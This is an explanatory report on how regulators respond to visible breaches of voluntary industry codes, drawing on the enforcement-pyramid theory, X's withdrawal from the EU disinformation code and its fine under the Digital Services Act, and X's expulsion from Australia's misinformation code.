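# How regulators respond when a signatory visibly breaches a voluntary code

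## Voluntary codes, visible breaches and the ways a regulator can respond

A voluntary code is a written set of commitments that a company may choose to sign and that is not in itself legally binding. Companies have signed codes on advertising, the promotion of medicines, late payment of suppliers, pollution, privacy, online disinformation and, more recently, the testing and security of advanced AI models. These codes may be called guidelines, pledges or codes of practice. Industry Canada (1998), then the Canadian government's industry department, treated them all as voluntary codes as long as no legislation required the commitments. Its research definition also includes commitments by a single organisation, so a pledge that a company writes and publishes itself counts as a code.

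A signatory is a company that has publicly signed all or part of a code. Many codes are run by a code body, an organisation that hears complaints and can suspend or expel members. Others have no such body, so nobody is responsible for noticing when a signatory breaches the code.

### Why companies sign and governments accept

Companies sign voluntary codes partly for their reputation and partly to avoid legislation. The OECD's *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015), a review of 23 consumer schemes, gives both reasons and adds that common standards can put competitors on an equal footing. An Australian government taskforce, in the Treasury's *Approaches to promoting and coordinating industry self-regulation*, said that industries regulate themselves to lift sales or to "head off" regulation.

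Reputation can put pressure on a whole industry at once. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Industry polls found that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so a careless firm's accidents also hurt the reputation of careful firms, which could do little about it alone. The industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a code of more than 100 management practices, and made it a condition of membership.

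Governments have their own reasons to use voluntary codes. Sometimes the law limits what they can require, as where rights of free expression restrict the rules they can impose on advertisers. The OECD notes that a code can also move the cost of monitoring onto industry. Codes are easier to amend than statutes and easier to apply across borders. However, *Voluntary Approaches, the Environment and the Law*, a study of Canadian practice, points to fewer sanctions and weak control over companies that do not sign. A consumer leaflet from the Government of Canada adds that a code can "block or delay" laws that the public needs. A company that signs to postpone a law gets the delay as soon as it signs, even if it later breaches the code.

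How much a government gives up depends on the type of code. In self-regulation, an industry writes and polices its own rules without a formal role for the state. In co-regulation, an industry code operates under a law or a public authority that oversees it or can step in. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2018/1808* (2018), on audiovisual media, distinguishes the two by whether there is a "legal link" between the code and the national legislator. Under co-regulation, public authorities recognise the scheme, audit its processes and help to fund it, and the state should be able to intervene if the scheme misses its objectives. A legal power to intervene when a code fails or a signatory refuses to comply is called a statutory backstop.

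Schemes do not always fit neatly into one category. The OECD places co-regulation on a continuum between self-regulation and government regulation, and found several schemes in which officials advised and monitored behind the scenes even though the state had no official role. A more practical way to classify a code is by who, if anyone, can still use a legal power after a company refuses to do what the code body asks.

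### Breach, withdrawal, refusal and revision

People often say a company has broken a code when it has done something else. Suppose a hotel-booking site signs a code committing it to show the full price, including fees, on the first page a customer sees.

- **Breach.** The site keeps the code's badge on its pages and adds a cleaning fee at checkout. Anyone with a screenshot can prove it, which makes this a visible breach.
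- **Withdrawal.** The site announces that it will leave the code on 1 June, takes the badge down, and starts adding the fee on 2 June.
- **Refusal.** A rival site never signs, and has added the fee at checkout all along.
- **Revision.** The site stays in, but the commitment changes from "all fees" to "all fees where practicable". The cleaning fee then appears at checkout under the new wording.

The customer faces the same surprise fee in each case, but the regulator's leverage over the company differs. Only in a breach has the company failed to keep a promise that was in force. Withdrawal ends the promise from that date but does not excuse the company's earlier conduct, and a company can withdraw from some commitments while keeping the rest. When the social network X left the European Union's disinformation code, officials who wanted to act on its later conduct had to find a duty outside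 the code.

Refusal to sign exposes a weakness in the code. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on AI governance, describes voluntary commitments as a minimum standard that binds only signatories. *The role of self-regulation*, from the trade publication edie, counts refusal to sign as one of the two main kinds of free-riding. The other is signing and only pretending to comply.

Revision is the hardest of the four to detect, because an outsider needs the old text to see that anything has changed. A company can also revise a promise most easily when it wrote the promise itself. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds that leading AI developers design their own commitments, define the risks those commitments address and revise them unilaterally.

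### The possible responses, from a quiet word to a new law

The table lists the responses roughly in order of force. "Referral" means that a code body formally hands an uncooperative company over to a public authority. "Deception law" means consumer or trade law that punishes misleading public statements.

| Response | Who can use it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Private dialogue | Code body, regulator or ministry | Access to the company, and some reason for it to listen |
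| Public criticism | Anyone, including researchers, rivals and the press | Public evidence, and an audience the company cares about |
| Suspension or expulsion | Code body | Rules that allow it, and a membership worth keeping |
| Referral | Code body | An authority with its own power over the conduct and the will to use it |
| Loss of a benefit tied to the code | Whoever grants the benefit, such as a licensing authority | A benefit that depends on compliance |
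| Action under contract or deception law | The other party to the contract; a consumer or trade authority | An enforceable agreement, or a public promise firm enough to mislead |
| Enforcement of an underlying statute, with the code as a yardstick | The regulator that administers the statute | A legal duty that covers the same conduct |
| Replacement of the code by law | Legislature, or an agency with rule-making power | Political support, evidence of failure, and time |

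Even a public authority may have only non-binding tools under the code itself. Article 45 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on online platforms that places extra duties on the largest of them, provides for codes of conduct. According to the text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, the European Commission and the board of national regulators publish their conclusions on how well a code is working. If there is systematic failure, they "may invite" the signatories to act, which is a mild form of public criticism.

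Expulsion is often weaker than it looks because it releases the company from its promise, so a signatory that wanted to leave anyway loses little. Code bodies also hesitate to expel members. The chemical association's stated policy was to expel members that persistently ignored Responsible Care, but it had expelled nobody by the time King and Lenox wrote about it. They note that competition law often restricts the penalties that rivals may impose on one another.

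Referral relies on another body's powers. King and Lenox contrast the chemical code with the US nuclear industry's own safety body, which twice passed its assessments to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In one of those cases, the commission ordered a shutdown. Losing a benefit can be just as serious. The OECD reports that some governments require financial firms to belong to a scheme as a condition of their operating licence, and can revoke the licence of a firm that defies the scheme. For a bank, losing its licence is worse than most fines, so the order in the table is only rough.

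Under deception law, a company's advertising can make its breach of a voluntary code unlawful. Under the European Union's *Directive 2005/29/EC* (2005), a trader misleads consumers by failing to keep a code commitment if the commitment is firm and verifiable, the trader advertises that the code binds it, and the failure is likely to sway an average consumer's decision. The hotel site with its badge and its "all fees included" promise would probably meet the test. A site that had promised to "strive for transparent pricing" would probably escape liability, because the directive excludes aspirational commitments. Vague drafting therefore protects a signatory from the consumer authority as well as from critics, who cannot prove a breach. Falsely claiming to have signed a code is a simpler offence, and it comes first on the European Union's list of practices that are unfair in all circumstances.

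Where a statute already covers the conduct, the code can serve as evidence of what good compliance looks like. Stieffatre reports in *European Commission officially integrates code of conduct on countering hate speech* that compliance with that code became part of large platforms' annual audit under the Digital Services Act. The Commission added that taking part in a code "does not in itself presume compliance" with the Act. A platform can therefore follow the code and still break the law, and it remains bound by the Act if it leaves the code.

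Replacing a code with law is the slowest response, and governments sometimes gain the most from it before the law is in place. In 2010 the US Federal Communications Commission proposed a rule against "bill shock", the unexpectedly large phone bill. The wireless industry's association rewrote its consumer code to address the problem, and the commission put its rule on hold while reserving the right to act if companies did not comply, according to the OECD. The European Union's *Directive 2010/13/EU* (2010), as amended, similarly allows member states to impose stricter rules on media companies, including where a national regulator concludes that a code is not effective enough. European carmakers' missed carbon dioxide target is another example of replacement by law.

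### The enforcement pyramid

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) sets out the best-known theory of how to choose among such responses. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to get past an old dispute over whether companies obey only when punished or whether persuasion is enough. They proposed that the regulator start with persuasion, punish the company if it does not cooperate, and forgive it once it does. Game theorists call this strategy tit-for-tat.

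Ayres and Braithwaite drew the available sanctions as a pyramid, wide at the bottom because most cases should end there. Their example rises from persuasion to a warning letter, civil fines, criminal prosecution, temporary suspension of a licence and permanent loss of it. A second pyramid applies to whole industries and has self-regulation at its base. The next level is "enforced self-regulation", in which companies write their own rules and the state ratifies them and enforces them if the companies do not. The top two levels are command regulation with discretionary punishment and then with automatic punishment. A voluntary code thus belongs at the base of the industry pyramid, but a regulator should respond to a single signatory's breach by moving up the sanctions pyramid.

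The argument for having many steps rests on credibility. If a regulator's only penalty is to take a television station off the air, the station knows that the penalty is too drastic to use for an ordinary offence, so the threat carries little weight. Intermediate steps give the regulator something it can plausibly do next. They also discourage delay. A rational company may put off even cheap compliance in the hope of negotiating a lower cost, but a penalty that grows with each refusal removes the gain from waiting. The book's central paradox is that the tougher the top of the pyramid is, the less often a regulator should need to go there.

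Ayres and Braithwaite had only suggestive evidence for this last claim. A study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies had found a group with enormous powers, such as closing a broadcaster or taking over a bank, that hardly ever used them and relied on persuasion instead. The data could not show whether those agencies achieved more than the others.

*Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) collects several criticisms of this approach. Where a failure could be catastrophic, a regulator may have to start near the top. Where competition influences companies more than regulators do, climbing step by step can waste effort. The approach can also be unfair, since a helpful company may get off lightly after causing widespread harm while a stubborn one is punished heavily for a minor breach. The upper steps may also be missing, or nobody may expect the regulator to use them. The paper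 cites official British reviews of penalties, which found that some regulators had no serious sanction. Others could prosecute, but courts set fines too low to deter a calculating offender, or the one large penalty was so severe that nobody expected it to be used. Even a regulator with a full set of tools may lack the evidence, money or political support to climb. In any of these situations persuasion fails because the company can see that nothing will follow it. Ayres and Braithwaite had said much the same about the television station, so the disagreement here is more about how often regulators have a usable next step than about the logic.

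Voluntary codes are especially likely to have missing steps, because a code body's own pyramid usually stops at expulsion and someone else must take any higher step. Responsible Care shows what can happen without those steps. King and Lenox compared the toxic emissions of member and non-member companies and found that firms dirtier than others in their sector were more likely to belong. Between 1990 and 1996, members cut their emissions no faster than non-members, and on some of the estimates more slowly. The nuclear scheme, which had a regulator behind it, has a much better reputation, but it also covered fewer companies, which faced less competition, so comparing the two schemes cannot show how much difference the regulator made.

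A more explicit threat does not always help either. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied US industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities kept their self-regulatory commitments more reliably when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor compliance records were the least likely to follow through. The finding on threats is in tension with the advice to display big sticks, though it fits the pyramid's principle of starting gently. The finding on monitoring suggests that inspection may produce some of the compliance that the theory attributes to punishment.

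### Why visible breaches cannot give a compliance rate

Suppose 100 companies sign a code and outsiders catch five of them breaking it. The true breach rate could be anywhere from 5%, if the other 95 comply, to 100%, if they are all hiding breaches. Hidden breaches can be very hard to count even where a law applies. Baldwin and Black note that official auditors called the number of undetected infringements in English sea fishing "impossible to determine".

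Collections of success stories have the opposite bias. The OECD acknowledges that its 23 schemes leave out areas where self-regulation did not work, and that most of them had no independent evaluation. Scoring every signatory avoids both kinds of selection but is limited by what information is public. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 AI companies on 30 indicators using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average was 53%. This figure measures disclosure, because a zero meant that the search had found no sufficient evidence from the company, which may have kept the commitment without saying so. King and Lenox could measure conduct only because US law required chemical plants to report their emissions whether or not they had joined the code.

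Publicly known cases also give a distorted picture of how regulators respond. When a regulator phones a company and the company quietly fixes the problem, there is usually no public record of the breach or the call. The best-known breaches are therefore disproportionately those where persuasion had already failed or nobody tried it.

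## X and the European Union's disinformation code

In May 2023 Twitter, now called X, left the European Union's voluntary code on disinformation. About thirty months later the European Commission, the EU's executive, fined it €120 million under the Digital Services Act. The fine was for three failures that would have been just as illegal if X had stayed in the code.

### From the 2022 code to formal proceedings

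The code dates from 2018. Platforms, search engines, advertisers, fact-checkers and civil society groups agreed a much stronger version in 2022, according to *The Code* on the Code of Conduct on Disinformation's official website. Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments* counts 128 measures in that version. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2025) lists the latest version's main promises as cutting off advertising income from disinformation, labelling political adverts, fighting manipulation of the services, and helping users, researchers and fact-checkers. Major platforms also committed to report on their work every six months, and the European Commission directs readers to a public online archive of the reports. Companies could choose which commitments to sign.

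Twitter signed the code before Elon Musk bought the company in late 2022. The reports that platforms filed in early 2023 were the first real test of its compliance under him. The Irish Times' *Twitter withdraws from EU disinformation code, commissioner says* recounts that Twitter was the only major platform that did not submit a complete report. In February 2023, the Commission said publicly that Twitter's report was short of data and contained no commitment to empower fact-checkers. The breach was visible because anyone could compare the report with those of Twitter's competitors. The Commission could do little more than criticise Twitter publicly, because no law backing the code applied to the company yet.

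The criticism did not keep Twitter in the code. Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, announced its departure in a tweet in late May. "You can run but you can't hide," he wrote, adding that his staff would be ready to enforce the DSA. Věra Jourová, the Commission's vice-president for values and transparency, acknowledged that the code was voluntary but warned that by leaving it Twitter had "attracted a lot of attention" and that officials would examine its compliance with EU law "vigorously and urgently". Musk had by then cut the company's entire Brussels office, which left the Commission with few contacts there.

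The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), which imposed the fine, records that the Commission had designated Twitter a "very large online platform" on 25 April 2023, a month before the withdrawal. That status brings the DSA's heaviest duties, backed by fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The duties applied to X from 28 August 2023, and X missed the first deadline, which was to deliver its risk assessment that day. On 5 September the Commission sent X questions about risks to elections and public debate, and X submitted the assessment nine days later.

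The Commission then sent X a formal request for information on 12 October, covering ten articles of the DSA. On 18 December 2023, less than seven months after X withdrew from the code, it opened proceedings against X in four cases. It sent X its preliminary findings in July 2024 and made its final decision on three of the four cases on 5 December 2025.

### What the fine punished

The Commission found that X had breached Articles 25(1), 39 and 40(12) of the DSA. A committee of the US House of Representatives released the text of the decision in January 2026, and the Commission published it months later, according to MLex's *X's EU digital services law fine decision published*. Fabbri's *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (2026) uses the leaked text to set out the evidence for each breach.

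Article 25(1) prohibits deceptive design. Twitter had given a blue checkmark to accounts whose identity it had confirmed. X kept the symbol but sold it to subscribers, including anonymous ones. Its staff spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds reviewing each application. Users who wanted to know what the checkmark now meant had to go through three clicks, a pop-up window and a separate help page. X also ranked paying subscribers' replies higher, which made the accounts that looked most trustworthy easier to see.

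Article 39 requires very large platforms to keep a public, searchable repository of the adverts they show. Users of X's repository had to choose one country and one named advertiser, which made it useless for discovering unknown campaigns. Each report took three minutes and twenty seconds to arrive, even if it was empty. The Commission traced the delay to the search tool, which made the user's browser check for updates 100 times at two-second intervals. A French research institute found that only 58% of the adverts shown to a sample of French users in 2023 and 2024 were in the repository.

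The third breach concerned Article 40(12), which entitles qualifying researchers to public data from the platform. Until November 2023, X offered them an unpublicised email address, a free data feed too small for research and a commercial feed costing up to $5,000. It then launched an application form, but approved nobody before 26 January 2024 and had rejected 95.8% of applications by May 2024. Its terms of service also banned scraping, the automated collection of data from web pages.

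Two of these subjects, advertising transparency and access for researchers, also appear in the code, but they overlap only partly. Article 39, for example, covers all adverts, while the code's labelling commitment covers political ones. The checkmark relates more loosely to the code's promise to fight manipulation. None of the three breaches concerns fact-checking, which was one of the Commission's two complaints in February 2023.

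All three duties apply to every very large platform, so a signatory that sold checkmarks the same way would also have broken Article 25(1).

### The court challenge and the action plan

heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations* lists three court cases that X and its owners filed on 16 February 2026: one by X's Irish company together with X Holdings, one by X.AI Holdings and one by Musk personally. The Commission had addressed its decision to all four, treating them jointly as "the provider of X". It borrowed this approach from competition law, under which a parent company and the subsidiary it controls can count as a single economic unit.

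That step is now the most contested part of the case. The official notice of the X.AI Holdings action, EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026), lists eight grounds. The company argues that a shareholder is not a "provider", that the competition-law doctrine does not apply under the DSA, and that the Commission denied it full access to the file. It also says the Commission read each of the three articles too broadly and fined the company for a period before the company existed. The company does not allege in any of the eight grounds that the Commission was retaliating for the withdrawal from the code.

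The US government has taken X's side. In September 2026 it applied to intervene in two of the cases (US Department of Justice, *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp*, 2026). It mainly objects that the Commission looked behind the corporate structure to reach Musk and companies unconnected with the platform. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who replied the next day that the EU had "a lot of evidence" and would defend its position. The EU's General Court had yet to rule. The intervention came while Brussels and Washington were negotiating over tariffs, and US officials had already attacked the DSA as censorship. Enforcing a statutory backstop against a company with such support is far harder politically for a regulator than criticising the company.

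X has nevertheless promised to fix two of the three breaches, and the Commission accepted its plan in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). Under the plan, X will improve the advert repository's search, make it respond faster and open it to automated queries. X will also give eligible researchers free access to public data and decide on their applications more quickly, and its terms will no longer forbid them to scrape. The announcement does not mention the checkmark.

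The board of national regulators had advised in June that the plan was insufficient, mainly because its auditing provisions were weak. The Commission clarified several points and accepted the plan anyway. X has six months to carry out the measures and must then submit an independent audit. The first outside check on whether its conduct has changed will therefore come in 2027, more than three and a half years after X left the code.

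### Whether a code backed by the DSA is still voluntary

Jourová's warning raised the question of whether a code under the DSA is really voluntary if leaving it can bring legal trouble. Soon after the withdrawal, the legal scholars Carl Vander Maelen and Rachel Griffin addressed this question in *Twitter's retreat from the Code of Practice on Disinformation*. Their answer depends on how several provisions of the Act interact.

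Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act require very large platforms to assess "systemic risks", including risks to elections and public debate, and to take reasonable measures against them. The Act leaves open what counts as reasonable. Under Article 45, the Commission can encourage codes of conduct that fill in the detail and can invite platforms to join them. Article 35 lists taking part in a code as one way to reduce a risk.

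Suppose a platform finds that false claims about polling dates spread on its service before every election. If it has signed the code and carried out the relevant measures, it can cite them in its defence when the Commission asks what it has done, though they may not be enough. If it has left the code, it has to show that some other measure deals with the problem, and the Commission may compare that measure with what signatories do.

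Two further provisions put pressure on platforms. Recital 104, part of the explanatory text at the front of the Act, says that if a platform refuses an invitation to join a code without proper explanation, the Commission may take this into account when deciding whether the platform broke the law. The yearly independent audit under Article 37 also covers a platform's commitments under a DSA code. Vander Maelen and Griffin conclude that platforms have strong incentives to join and comply, and that the Commission's "invitation" may feel more like an order.

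They see advantages in this because earlier codes were unenforceable, and concrete commitments would let regulators and outsiders compare platforms over time. But they worry that the EU may be overstepping its powers, and that officials could threaten fines to make platforms "voluntarily" suppress lawful but controversial posts.

The X case supports their argument less than the order of events suggests. The Commission did scrutinise Twitter after it left the code, as Jourová had promised, but it had already designated the company under the DSA and would have supervised it anyway. Meta stayed in the code and has still faced formal DSA proceedings since April 2024. Recital 104 could hardly have applied in May 2023, because the DSA's duties did not yet bind Twitter and the disinformation code was not yet a DSA code. The December 2025 decision contains no finding under Article 35, the provision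 through which a code has most of its influence. None of the three breaches depended on whether X had removed a particular post or left it up, so the case does not support the concern about lawful speech.

X also remains free to stay out of the code. Under Article 75 of the DSA, a platform that has broken the law can offer to join a relevant code as part of its remedy. The measures the Commission announced in July 2026 include no such promise from X.

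Their argument is more persuasive for a company that wants to stay on good terms with the Commission and needs an efficient way to show it has met a vague duty. Such a company may well feel unable to refuse. But a recital guides interpretation without creating a duty, a platform can decline an invitation and give its reasons, and the code's preamble allows any signatory to withdraw. The code is therefore voluntary in law, though in practice a company's freedom to refuse or leave depends on how much it fears an Article 35 case. It soon became clear that the largest signatories did not fear such a case enough to keep all their promises.

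### The 2025 conversion and the retreat from fact-checking

On 13 February 2025, at the signatories' request, the European Commission and the board of national regulators endorsed the disinformation code as a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, with effect from 1 July. This changed the code from self-regulation, with officials pressing from outside, to a form of co-regulation. The annual audit now covers the code's commitments, and the Commission calls the code a "significant and meaningful benchmark" for judging whether very large platforms comply with the Act.

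Google, Microsoft, Meta and TikTok all reduced their commitments before the code took effect. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* found a 31% reduction across the large platforms in early 2025. The deepest cuts were to commitments on fact-checking, the transparency of political advertising and support for researchers. The Commission was then pursuing X on subjects close to the last two.

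This was a partial withdrawal. Auditors check only the commitments a platform has made, so the withdrawal also removed the dropped commitments from the audit. A platform that doubted it could pass had an obvious reason to drop a commitment before July.

The audit cannot be the whole explanation, though. Agence Europe called it a paradox that the same platforms had taken the initiative in bringing the EU's code on hate speech under the DSA, where it faces the same kind of audit. The most likely difference is the burden of compliance. As Vander Maelen and Griffin point out, the DSA had already overtaken most of the hate speech code, which dealt largely with the reporting and removal of illegal posts. Signing it again therefore added few obligations. The DSA does not oblige platforms to pay for or display fact-checks, so each fact-checking commitment in the disinformation code went beyond what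 the law required. Politics probably mattered too, since the new US administration was publicly hostile to European rules on online speech.

The European Fact-Checking Standards Network's *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) was more critical. The network, whose members have an obvious interest in these commitments, said that some platforms had ignored their promises for years and were now formally abandoning them while still presenting themselves as signatories. The second complaint matters to anyone who relies on the list of 42 signatories on the code's website, because being listed does not show which commitments a company has kept.

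Google changed its conduct as well as its promises, announcing in June 2025 that it would stop showing fact-check snippets (short summaries of fact-checkers' verdicts) in its search results. EFCSN's *Report September 2025* (2025) treats the decision as a symbol of the wider retreat.

### What outsiders measured and what the Commission did

Independent reviewers had found gaps before the cuts. The European Digital Media Observatory, a research consortium, assessed Facebook, Instagram, Google Search, YouTube, Bing, LinkedIn and TikTok over the first half of 2024. Its *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025) examined how far the companies' reported actions met core commitments on transparency, media literacy, fact-checking and research access. On fact-checking, according to Pulse-Z's *From Promises to PR*, only Google was rated "high", while Meta, Microsoft and TikTok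 were rated "low" or "partial". The companies described the labels they put on misleading posts but rarely explained how well the labels worked.

Google announced the end of the search snippets within a year of the period EDMO studied, so its top rating did not remain a good guide to its behaviour. The fact-checkers' network then reviewed the platforms' reports for the second half of 2024 and found that the platforms still did not fully comply with the relevant commitments. Like Wang and colleagues' scores for AI companies, both reviews relied heavily on what companies chose to report, so they are weaker evidence of what users saw.

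The 31% figure, from Democracy Reporting International, measures the drop in commitments rather than compliance with them. Such a drop can make later compliance scores look better. A platform that keeps 60 of its 100 commitments scores 60%. If it then drops 31 of the 40 it was breaking, it keeps 60 of 69 and scores 87%, without having changed anything it does. A useful measurement for this code needs to include the number of commitments alongside the share kept, and ideally check every company against a fixed list of measures.

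The Commission responded to the gaps mostly with encouragement. When it endorsed the conversion, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that she would "engage with the signatories" to ensure effective efforts. Digital Journal reported at the same time that the EU considered fact-checking effective but that the code did not require it. The conversion went ahead on 1 July with the reduced commitments. The Commission could still have argued under Article 35 that a platform without fact-checking or something equally good was failing to reduce a systemic risk. That case would have been harder to make than the one against X, where the Commission had described the infringements as "self-explanatory".

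Other platforms have continued to report. Digital Watch's *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports* describes the first full round of reports since the code's conversion, which covered July to December 2025 and included Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok. X was by then well into its third year outside the code.

The Commission has since used the duty to reduce risks against a signatory, though for a different harm. On 3 December 2026 it preliminarily found that Meta had failed to assess and reduce the risk of scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists suggested remedies that include verifying advertisers, training reviewers and sharing warnings with banks, but not restoring any of the fact-checking commitments that the platforms dropped in 2025.

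## X's expulsion from Australia's misinformation code

The body that runs Australia's misinformation code expelled X six months after X left the European Union's equivalent. The breach was easy to prove, and the committee that heard the complaint ruled within eight weeks. But Australia had no counterpart to the EU's Digital Services Act, so expulsion left X with no duties on misinformation there.

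### How the code works

In December 2019, after a competition inquiry into digital platforms, the Australian government asked the technology industry to write a code on misinformation. The Digital Industry Group Inc. (DIGI), a trade association whose members include Apple, Google and Meta, published one in February 2021. It covers both disinformation, which people spread deliberately, and misinformation, which they pass on innocently. Twitter was one of the original signatories.

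*Digital platforms' efforts under voluntary arrangements to combat misinformation and disinformation* (2024), a report by Australia's media regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), lists two mandatory commitments for every signatory. Signatories must adopt measures that reduce the risk of harm from false content, and they must tell the public what those measures are. The first commitment includes giving users a way to report content that violates the platform's own policies, although a software company such as Adobe can mark this as not applicable. Signatories can also opt in to commitments on advertising income, fake accounts, media literacy, political adverts and support for researchers. Platforms with more than a million monthly users in Australia report on their progress every year, and a reviewer hired by DIGI comments on the reports.

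Since October 2021 members of the public have been able to complain to DIGI if they believe a signatory has materially breached the code. DIGI does not take complaints about individual posts. It passes eligible complaints to a sub-committee, which InnovationAus describes as having at least two members who neither work for nor represent the relevant technology companies. A DIGI employee attends as secretary but has no say in the decision. In a statement when the system opened, ACMA's chair, Nerida O'Loughlin, worried that complaints about opt-in commitments would be treated differently from complaints about mandatory ones. The Consumers' Federation of Australia reposted the statement as *Digital platforms complaints process a positive step*.

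ACMA assesses the yearly reports, encourages more companies to sign and advises the government on how well the code is working. It cannot punish a breach, and tells the public on its advice page, *Online disinformation and misinformation*, that it has "no power to action your complaint or enforce compliance".

### The complaint about the Voice referendum

In October 2023 Australians voted on whether to create the Voice to Parliament, a body that would have advised parliament on matters affecting Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people. Under its policy at the time, X might label or remove false claims about how to vote or about rigged ballots. In 2021 it gave users a tool for reporting such posts, but it removed the tool in September 2023, according to Information Age's *X kicked off misinformation code for serious breach*.

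Reset Tech Australia, a research group that was campaigning for tougher regulation of platforms, noticed the change on 26 September. According to its *Statement on removal of X's signatory status*, Reset contacted X the next day, heard nothing and complained to DIGI on 3 October, though DIGI dates the complaint to 5 October. Reset argued that X had breached provision 5.11 of the code, which requires signatories to let users report content that violates the platform's policies. DIGI confirmed that the tool was missing and sent the complaint to the sub-committee on 6 October.

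*Confirmation that X Corp (formerly Twitter Inc) closed and left closed, accessible* (North Coast Voices, 2023) reprints the sub-committee's account of what happened next. The sub-committee called a video meeting for 13 November. An X executive agreed to attend, then pulled out less than two hours beforehand, citing ill health. X promised to send documents in its defence the following day but never did. The sub-committee then sent written questions with a deadline of 21 November, which X ignored.

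On 27 November the sub-committee found that X had committed a serious breach and withdrew its signatory status. The sub-committee's rules allowed this penalty for a serious breach if the company refused to cooperate or could no longer correct the problem. One of the rules' examples of a serious breach matched the case: failing for an extended period, without reasonable excuse, to give the public a way to report violations. The sub-committee gave X no chance to fix the problem, because "no correction made now could remedy the breach". The referendum had already taken place, although the tool was still missing on the day of the decision.

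There was strong evidence that users could not report political misinformation on X. Reset, DIGI and an RMIT University team that surveyed the site at the sub-committee's request had each found this. X never offered an excuse, though it might have had a reasonable one.

### What expulsion changed

Expulsion was the strongest action DIGI could take, but it also released X from the code's reporting commitments, as Brookes pointed out in *Musk shtick* on the day of the decision. X would otherwise have had to submit its next yearly report in May 2024. DIGI hears complaints only about signatories, so the public could no longer complain to it about X, as Reset had just done. Michael Davis, whose research centre had helped DIGI draft the code, compared the penalty to "expelling a student for truancy" in an analysis for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2023).

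ACMA thought the decision reinforced the code's integrity but called the loss of signatory status a "blunt instrument". It asked X about the matter and received no reply. ACMA also had difficulty getting information from X after two stabbings in Sydney in April 2024. In the first, a man killed six people at a shopping centre in Bondi Junction, and false claims about his identity spread widely online. The second took place at a church in the suburb of Wakeley. On 17 April ACMA asked signatories and several other platforms how they had dealt with misinformation about the attacks. X met the regulator to discuss the request but had still not supplied the information when ACMA published its report that September. ACMA found this particularly worrying because the Australian Broadcasting Corporation had traced how a false accusation spread on X after the first attack.

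The public may have lost little information when X stopped reporting. ACMA found the remaining signatories' reports inconsistent and hard to use. Redbubble, an online marketplace, gave no Australian figures for nine of the outcomes it had signed up to. Meta said in one report that it removed 180,000 pieces of content from Australian accounts in 2021, then gave the same number as a global total in a later report. None of the signatories had made visible progress towards setting targets by which outsiders could judge them. Even so, a 2024 report from X would have given ACMA and researchers something to question, and a false statement in it could have led to another complaint.

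Membership of DIGI, the trade association, is separate from signing its misinformation code. DIGI had dropped Twitter from its list of members in late 2023, but Information Age (2025) found that DIGI listed X as a member again on 1 February 2024, a little over nine weeks after the expulsion. For more than a year, X then belonged to a body that lobbies on online safety rules and helps to write them, without being bound by that body's misinformation code. DIGI suspended X in June 2025 for not paying that year's membership fee. X insisted that it was "a paid-up member", and DIGI later confirmed that it had received the money but not whether it would reinstate the company.

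X has not returned to the Australian code. It is not among the eight signatories ACMA lists, which include Google, Meta and TikTok. By contrast, some members of British codes on medicines and late payment worked to get their suspensions lifted.

### Why having no policy would have been safer

Davis noted that the decision was based entirely on X's failure to provide a way of reporting violations of its own policies, and that signatories choose those policies themselves. This creates an odd incentive to have fewer policies. During a referendum, for example, one platform might ban false claims about polling dates but remove the button for reporting them, while another has no rule about such claims and has never offered a button. Only the first would breach provision 5.11, because the second platform's users have no violation to report, even though they are no better protected.

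X could therefore have avoided this breach by deleting its policy on elections before it removed the tool. Platforms do drop such policies. ACMA noted in 2024 that X no longer enforced its rules on COVID-19 misinformation, and the sub-committee had received no complaint about that change.

The first mandatory commitment limits the incentive somewhat. A large social network with no measures against electoral falsehoods might struggle to show that it was reducing the risk of harm. But the code lets each signatory decide which measures are proportionate, so a complainant would have to argue that the platform had done too little, which is much harder to prove than a missing button.

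The code also does not test whether the reporting tool works. In August 2023 Reset reported 99 posts containing false or misleading claims about Australian elections to TikTok, Facebook and X, including 50 to X. The vast majority were still online ten days later, according to Reset Tech Australia's *Response to the Exposure Draft Communications Legislation Amendment (Combatting Misinformation and Disinformation)* (2023). Reset chose the posts itself and tracked them only briefly, so the result is not a general failure rate. Still, a signatory that kept its reporting tool but ignored most reports would have had a good defence to the complaint that led to X's expulsion.

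Reset's other complaint to DIGI, about Meta's yearly report, faced a similar difficulty. Under DIGI's rules, the sub-committee could find a breach only if something in the report was "materially false", so leaving out useful information was not enough. Meta offered to add details about its moderation and fact-checking to its next report, Reset rejected the offer, and the sub-committee dismissed the complaint. By September 2024 the sub-committee had considered only these two complaints, a number ACMA thought low given how concerned Australians were about misinformation.

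Tying the duty to each platform's own policies makes sense because it kept the sub-committee from deciding which claims about the Voice were true, and the sub-committee stressed that it had not considered any content. But DIGI could remove the odd incentive without making the sub-committee judge content. The code could require every social network to offer a reporting channel for electoral falsehoods during a national vote, whatever its policy on removing them, and require signatories to give public notice before dropping a policy.

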